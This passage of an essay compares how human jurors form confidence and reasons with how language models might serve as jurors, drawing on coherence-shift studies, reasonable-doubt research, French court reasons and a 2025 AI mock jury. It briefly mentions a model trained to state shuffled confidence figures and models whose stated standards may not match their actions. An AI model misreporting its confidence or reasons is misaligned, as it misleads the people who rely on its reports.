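A juror's view of the evidence also changes as she moves towards a verdict. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students an invented libel case. An investor called Smith had posted a negative message online about a software company, Quest, which then went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which was subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which wasn't.

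Before the students heard about the case, they rated similar claims about unrelated people and companies. After giving a verdict, they rated the claims in the case itself. The combined scale runs from −5 (most favorable to Smith) to 5 (most favorable to Quest).

| Verdict | Students | Average before the case | Average after the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For Quest | 26 | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For Smith | 22 | −0.20 | −1.56 |

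The two groups started close together and ended far apart, as their views on all six points shifted towards the verdict they reached. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. Some of the shift could be reasonable, since a spiteful man is more likely to post an unfounded message. But Smith's motives have no bearing on whether the internet resembles a telephone system, and after the verdict the students' answers to those two questions were also correlated.

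Half of these students also rated the points before their final verdict, while still expecting more information. Their ratings had already shifted and hardly moved afterwards, so the shift seems to help produce the verdict rather than only justify it later. But the students had just said which way they were leaning, and some may already have made up their minds. The table leaves out six others who changed sides after this stage.

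Engel reports a similar experiment by Simon with a criminal case. People who convicted lowered their average rating of the evidence for the defence from 1.18 to −0.94, on a scale from −5 to 5. People who acquitted lowered their rating of the evidence against the defendant from 1.02 to 0.02. The shift looks larger among those who convicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* that when people change their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changes with it. Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015) report in *The Coherence Effect* that their feelings about the people involved shift too. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that courts misunderstand this process and make systematic errors as a result. The process resembles the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found in small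 language models, which raised a model's confidence in an answer because the model had given it.

### Certainty and accuracy

Because courts rarely learn who was guilty, the evidence on how well jurors' confidence tracks the truth is indirect.

In the Quest case, 36 of the 48 students gave one of the two highest confidence ratings on a five-point scale. No more than 26 students chose the same verdict, so if the case had a right answer, at least ten of the highly confident students got it wrong. The case may not have had a right answer, because the students also had to decide whether society should regulate speech online. But Engel notes that people with the largest coherence shifts also tend to be the most confident, so part of a juror's reported certainty may reflect how far she has reshaped the evidence.

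Experience doesn't clearly help. Engel cites research in which professional judges were only slightly better than laypeople at tasks such as assessing an eyewitness's credibility, but far more confident. If the pharmacy case depended on the shop assistant's identification, a judge's greater confidence about her credibility would be weak evidence that the judge was right.

People can also fail to respond to the strength of the evidence. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Glöckner and Engel, 2013) reports experiments in which even very large changes in the probabilities given to participants did not affect conviction rates when the overall facts stayed the same. A language model whose verdicts stayed the same despite such changes would fail the tracking test.

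*Jury Decision Making* is more favorable to jurors, concluding that juries generally weigh evidence and apply the law well. Both findings could be right if the evidence in most trials is clear, because juries could then usually reach sound verdicts even though their confidence is a poor guide in close cases.

### Putting a number on reasonable doubt

A conduct test compares a person's certainty with the certainty she needs to convict, but people disagree widely about how much they need. Engel cites two sets of estimates for "beyond a reasonable doubt", one ranging from 51 to 91 percent and the other from 30 to 100 percent. Blackstone's ratio implies about 91 percent.

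The wording of the definition matters a great deal. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson tested two American definitions on British adults eligible for jury service, with 50 people for each. One group read about proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in important matters, and said on average that they would need 89.1 percent proof to be willing to find someone guilty (standard deviation 8). The other group read about doubt that would make a reasonable person hesitate, and said on average that 39.9 percent doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty (standard deviation 28).

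Dhami and colleagues conclude that the second wording lowers the standard. It may, but the two averages measure different things. Someone who hesitates only when her doubt reaches 40 percent would presumably convict when she was a little over 60 percent sure, which is well below 89 percent but above 40. This difference doesn't as easily explain the large standard deviation, which means that people given the same sentence had very different amounts of doubt in mind. Earlier research by the same group suggests that even one person may count anything from about 50 to over 90 percent as meeting the standard.

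Judges aren't necessarily more consistent than language models. Swiss civil courts, like German ones, must be fully convinced of a claim, and legal writers who put a number on this usually say more than 90 percent. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, surveyed Swiss judges and judicial clerks, who also gave a high figure when he asked them directly. Yet they were as likely to accept a claim as to reject it when they were only 63 percent convinced that the facts behind it were true. A sample of the German public had a similar threshold. Criminal judges may be stricter. But if a language model said it needed near certainty and then acted at 63 percent, critics would reasonably say it didn't mean what it said.

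People do respond to the standard of proof, even if they can't quantify it well. Glöckner and Engel found that people convicted less often when given American instructions on reasonable doubt than when given the civil standard, as the law intends. The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed their behavior when the consequences of mistakes became more serious, but the models in the DeepMind study did adjust to an explicit threshold.

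A small addition to the instructions can also undermine the standard. Cicchini and White (2017), in *The Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions*, found that mock jurors convicted significantly more often when the instructions told them to search for the truth and not for doubt. The added instruction arguably changes the jurors' task, so the result needn't mean that their beliefs were unstable.

### Engel's defence of the question

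Engel knows most of this research and still defends the continental rule. Courts must decide complicated cases on incomplete evidence, and he thinks nobody can do this by calculation. Intuition can combine large amounts of information and reach a conclusion anyway, but prejudice or a clever lawyer can mislead it. The law therefore needs a way to make people use their intuition more carefully.

Engel thinks that asking a juror whether she is personally convinced reminds her that she will be responsible for the result. Experiments show that people who feel accountable put in more effort and think in more complex ways. He expects her to want a story that has fewer gaps and is more clearly better than the alternatives before she convicts.

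His laboratory's experiments give this some support. In two studies, some participants received the reasonable-doubt instruction and others the civil one. Those given the reasonable-doubt instruction mostly required a higher probability of guilt before convicting, though some convicted at a probability Engel calls "disturbingly low". This group also tended to downgrade the incriminating evidence less when acquitting. Many seem to have acquitted because the proof fell short, without convincing themselves that the defendant was innocent.

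Other parts of the argument are less secure. Engel thinks that the instruction works through a "somatic marker", an emotional signal that steers people away from serious risks. In the gambling experiment that provides the best-known evidence for such signals, healthy people soon learned to avoid lotteries with large prizes and ruinous losses, but patients with damage to a brain area that brings emotion into decisions kept choosing them and went bankrupt. Engel finds it plausible that a similar signal is attached to a juror's level of confidence, but writes that this "still awaits the empirical test". He also concedes that society can't check whether the instruction worked on a particular juror, and that there are no sanctions if it didn't.

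Engel's experiments used translated American instructions, so they didn't test the question in France's article 353. Assize jurors also vote in secret and never have to defend their votes, which may weaken any feeling of accountability. Researchers could compare mock jurors who get the French question with others who get the same rules without it, and run the same comparison on a language model. If the question made the model no more careful, Engel's reason for asking it would not apply to the model.

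### The reasons people give

People are often wrong about why they made a choice. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. In later experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Claude did something similar when it accepted the word "bread" as its own after Lindsey had altered its activations.

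A juror can misremember her earlier views and so not notice that they have changed. Holyoak and Simon asked a second, smaller group of students to recall the ratings they had given before they read the Quest case. Those who had found for Smith remembered an average rating of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Those who had found for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With only 18 students, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011) describes a related experiment by Pennington and Hastie, in which people falsely remembered statements that fitted their verdict as part of the evidence.

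People seem to misjudge how they became confident, and the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied has the same weakness. But none of this shows that people misreport how confident they are. The Quest students may well have been as confident as they said.

The written reasons of French assize courts are another possible source of evidence about what convinces jurors. In *La motivation en actes*, Perrocheau, Zerouki-Cottin and colleagues (2017) analyzed 317 decisions from 2012 and 2013, the first two years in which the courts had to give reasons. They also interviewed about thirty judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court reporters. In 54 percent of the decisions, the reasons were essentially a detailed list of the evidence against the accused. Another 12 percent argued a point of fact or law, such as why a killing was premeditated. In 4.5 percent, the court asserted its conclusions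 with little or no evidence beyond a confession, and the researchers doubt that these assertions count as reasons.

The length and style of the reasons depended heavily on the presiding judge. Some judges prepare drafts during the hearing, before the jurors have deliberated. Others write afterwards and show the text to the jurors, who sometimes ask for changes. Everyone interviewed insisted that the reasons must reflect the deliberation. But a judge who drafts before the vote can only predict what will convince the jurors, and a list of evidence doesn't show how much each item mattered to any of them.

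The reasons courts give are more informative about acquittals. Of the 34 defendants the courts acquitted completely, 28 were acquitted because of doubt. In those cases the courts were saying that they weren't convinced of guilt, not that they believed the accused was innocent. The duty to give reasons may also improve deliberation. Presiding judges told the researchers that if they explain the duty at the start, jurors have to identify the evidence behind their conviction and argue for it. That fits Engel's view that people think differently when they know a written justification will follow.

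### Three AI jurors and a real judge

On 24 October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in the North Carolina mock trial. The prosecution claimed that a 17-year-old Black student had helped rob a younger white student by standing threateningly behind him while someone else demanded money. According to UNC School of Law, ChatGPT at first leaned towards convicting, Claude favored acquittal and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit, although the judge in the real case had convicted the student.

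Nobody has independent knowledge of what the real teenager intended, so we can't tell whether the judge or the AI jurors got it right. The failed appeal doesn't settle the question, since an appeal court normally doesn't try the case again. The judge and the AI jurors also had different evidence, since the judge heard the real witnesses and the AI jurors read a transcript of law students playing them. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the simulation and presided over it, had defended the real teenager, and his view of the case may have influenced how he presented the facts.

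The three votes also count for less than three independent opinions, because the models read one another's arguments before they agreed. ChatGPT changed its vote without any new evidence. It may have noticed a gap in the prosecution's case, or it may have gone along with the others, as human jurors sometimes do. Repeating the trial many times, with the models voting before and after discussion, would show how stable their verdicts were, but not whether the verdicts were correct.

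Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that models with confidence scores of around 0.55 called themselves "undecided". If 0.55 was a probability of guilt, he said, the verdict should have been not guilty. He suspected that the models didn't understand the standard of proof. He may be right, but a juror can be undecided about what happened and still know that she has to acquit. Some people set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt as low as 51 percent, and by that standard 0.55 would be enough to convict.

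### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

It would be unfair to reject a machine merely because its explanation might not describe what produced its verdict, since jurors can't reliably give such an explanation either. It would also be unfair to reject it merely for not applying a precise threshold, since even judges don't seem to apply one.

There are still good reasons to presume that a juror who says she is convinced really is. The other people in the courtroom have been convinced of things themselves, and they know why someone might pretend, for example to get home early. Findings about one group of people are also likely to hold for the next jury. Simon, Snow and Read found similar coherence shifts in people with different attitudes, and *Jury Decision Making* attributes jurors' errors to universal features of human psychology. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the North Carolina panel,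 said that jurors draw on their own lives, such as how they made decisions at 15. She saw none of that in the AI jurors' discussion.

Courts can't presume as much about a language model. Its confidence may behave differently from the previous version's, and its developer can change how it reports confidence with a single training run. Cacioli trained a copy of Gemma to state shuffled confidence figures, which nobody can do to a juror between trials.

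A shared psychology also means shared mistakes. If all twelve jurors trust the shop assistant more than they should, discussing her evidence may only make them surer.

Accountability supports the presumption too, but less for jurors than for judges. A judge has to sign her reasons, another court can overturn her decision, and she can lose her position for misconduct. A juror can go to prison for taking a bribe, but if she votes "yes" without being convinced, the secret ballot makes it very unlikely that anyone will find out. She stays honest mostly because of her conscience, which article 353 appeals to. Most people have a conscience, and nobody has yet shown that a language model has anything equivalent.
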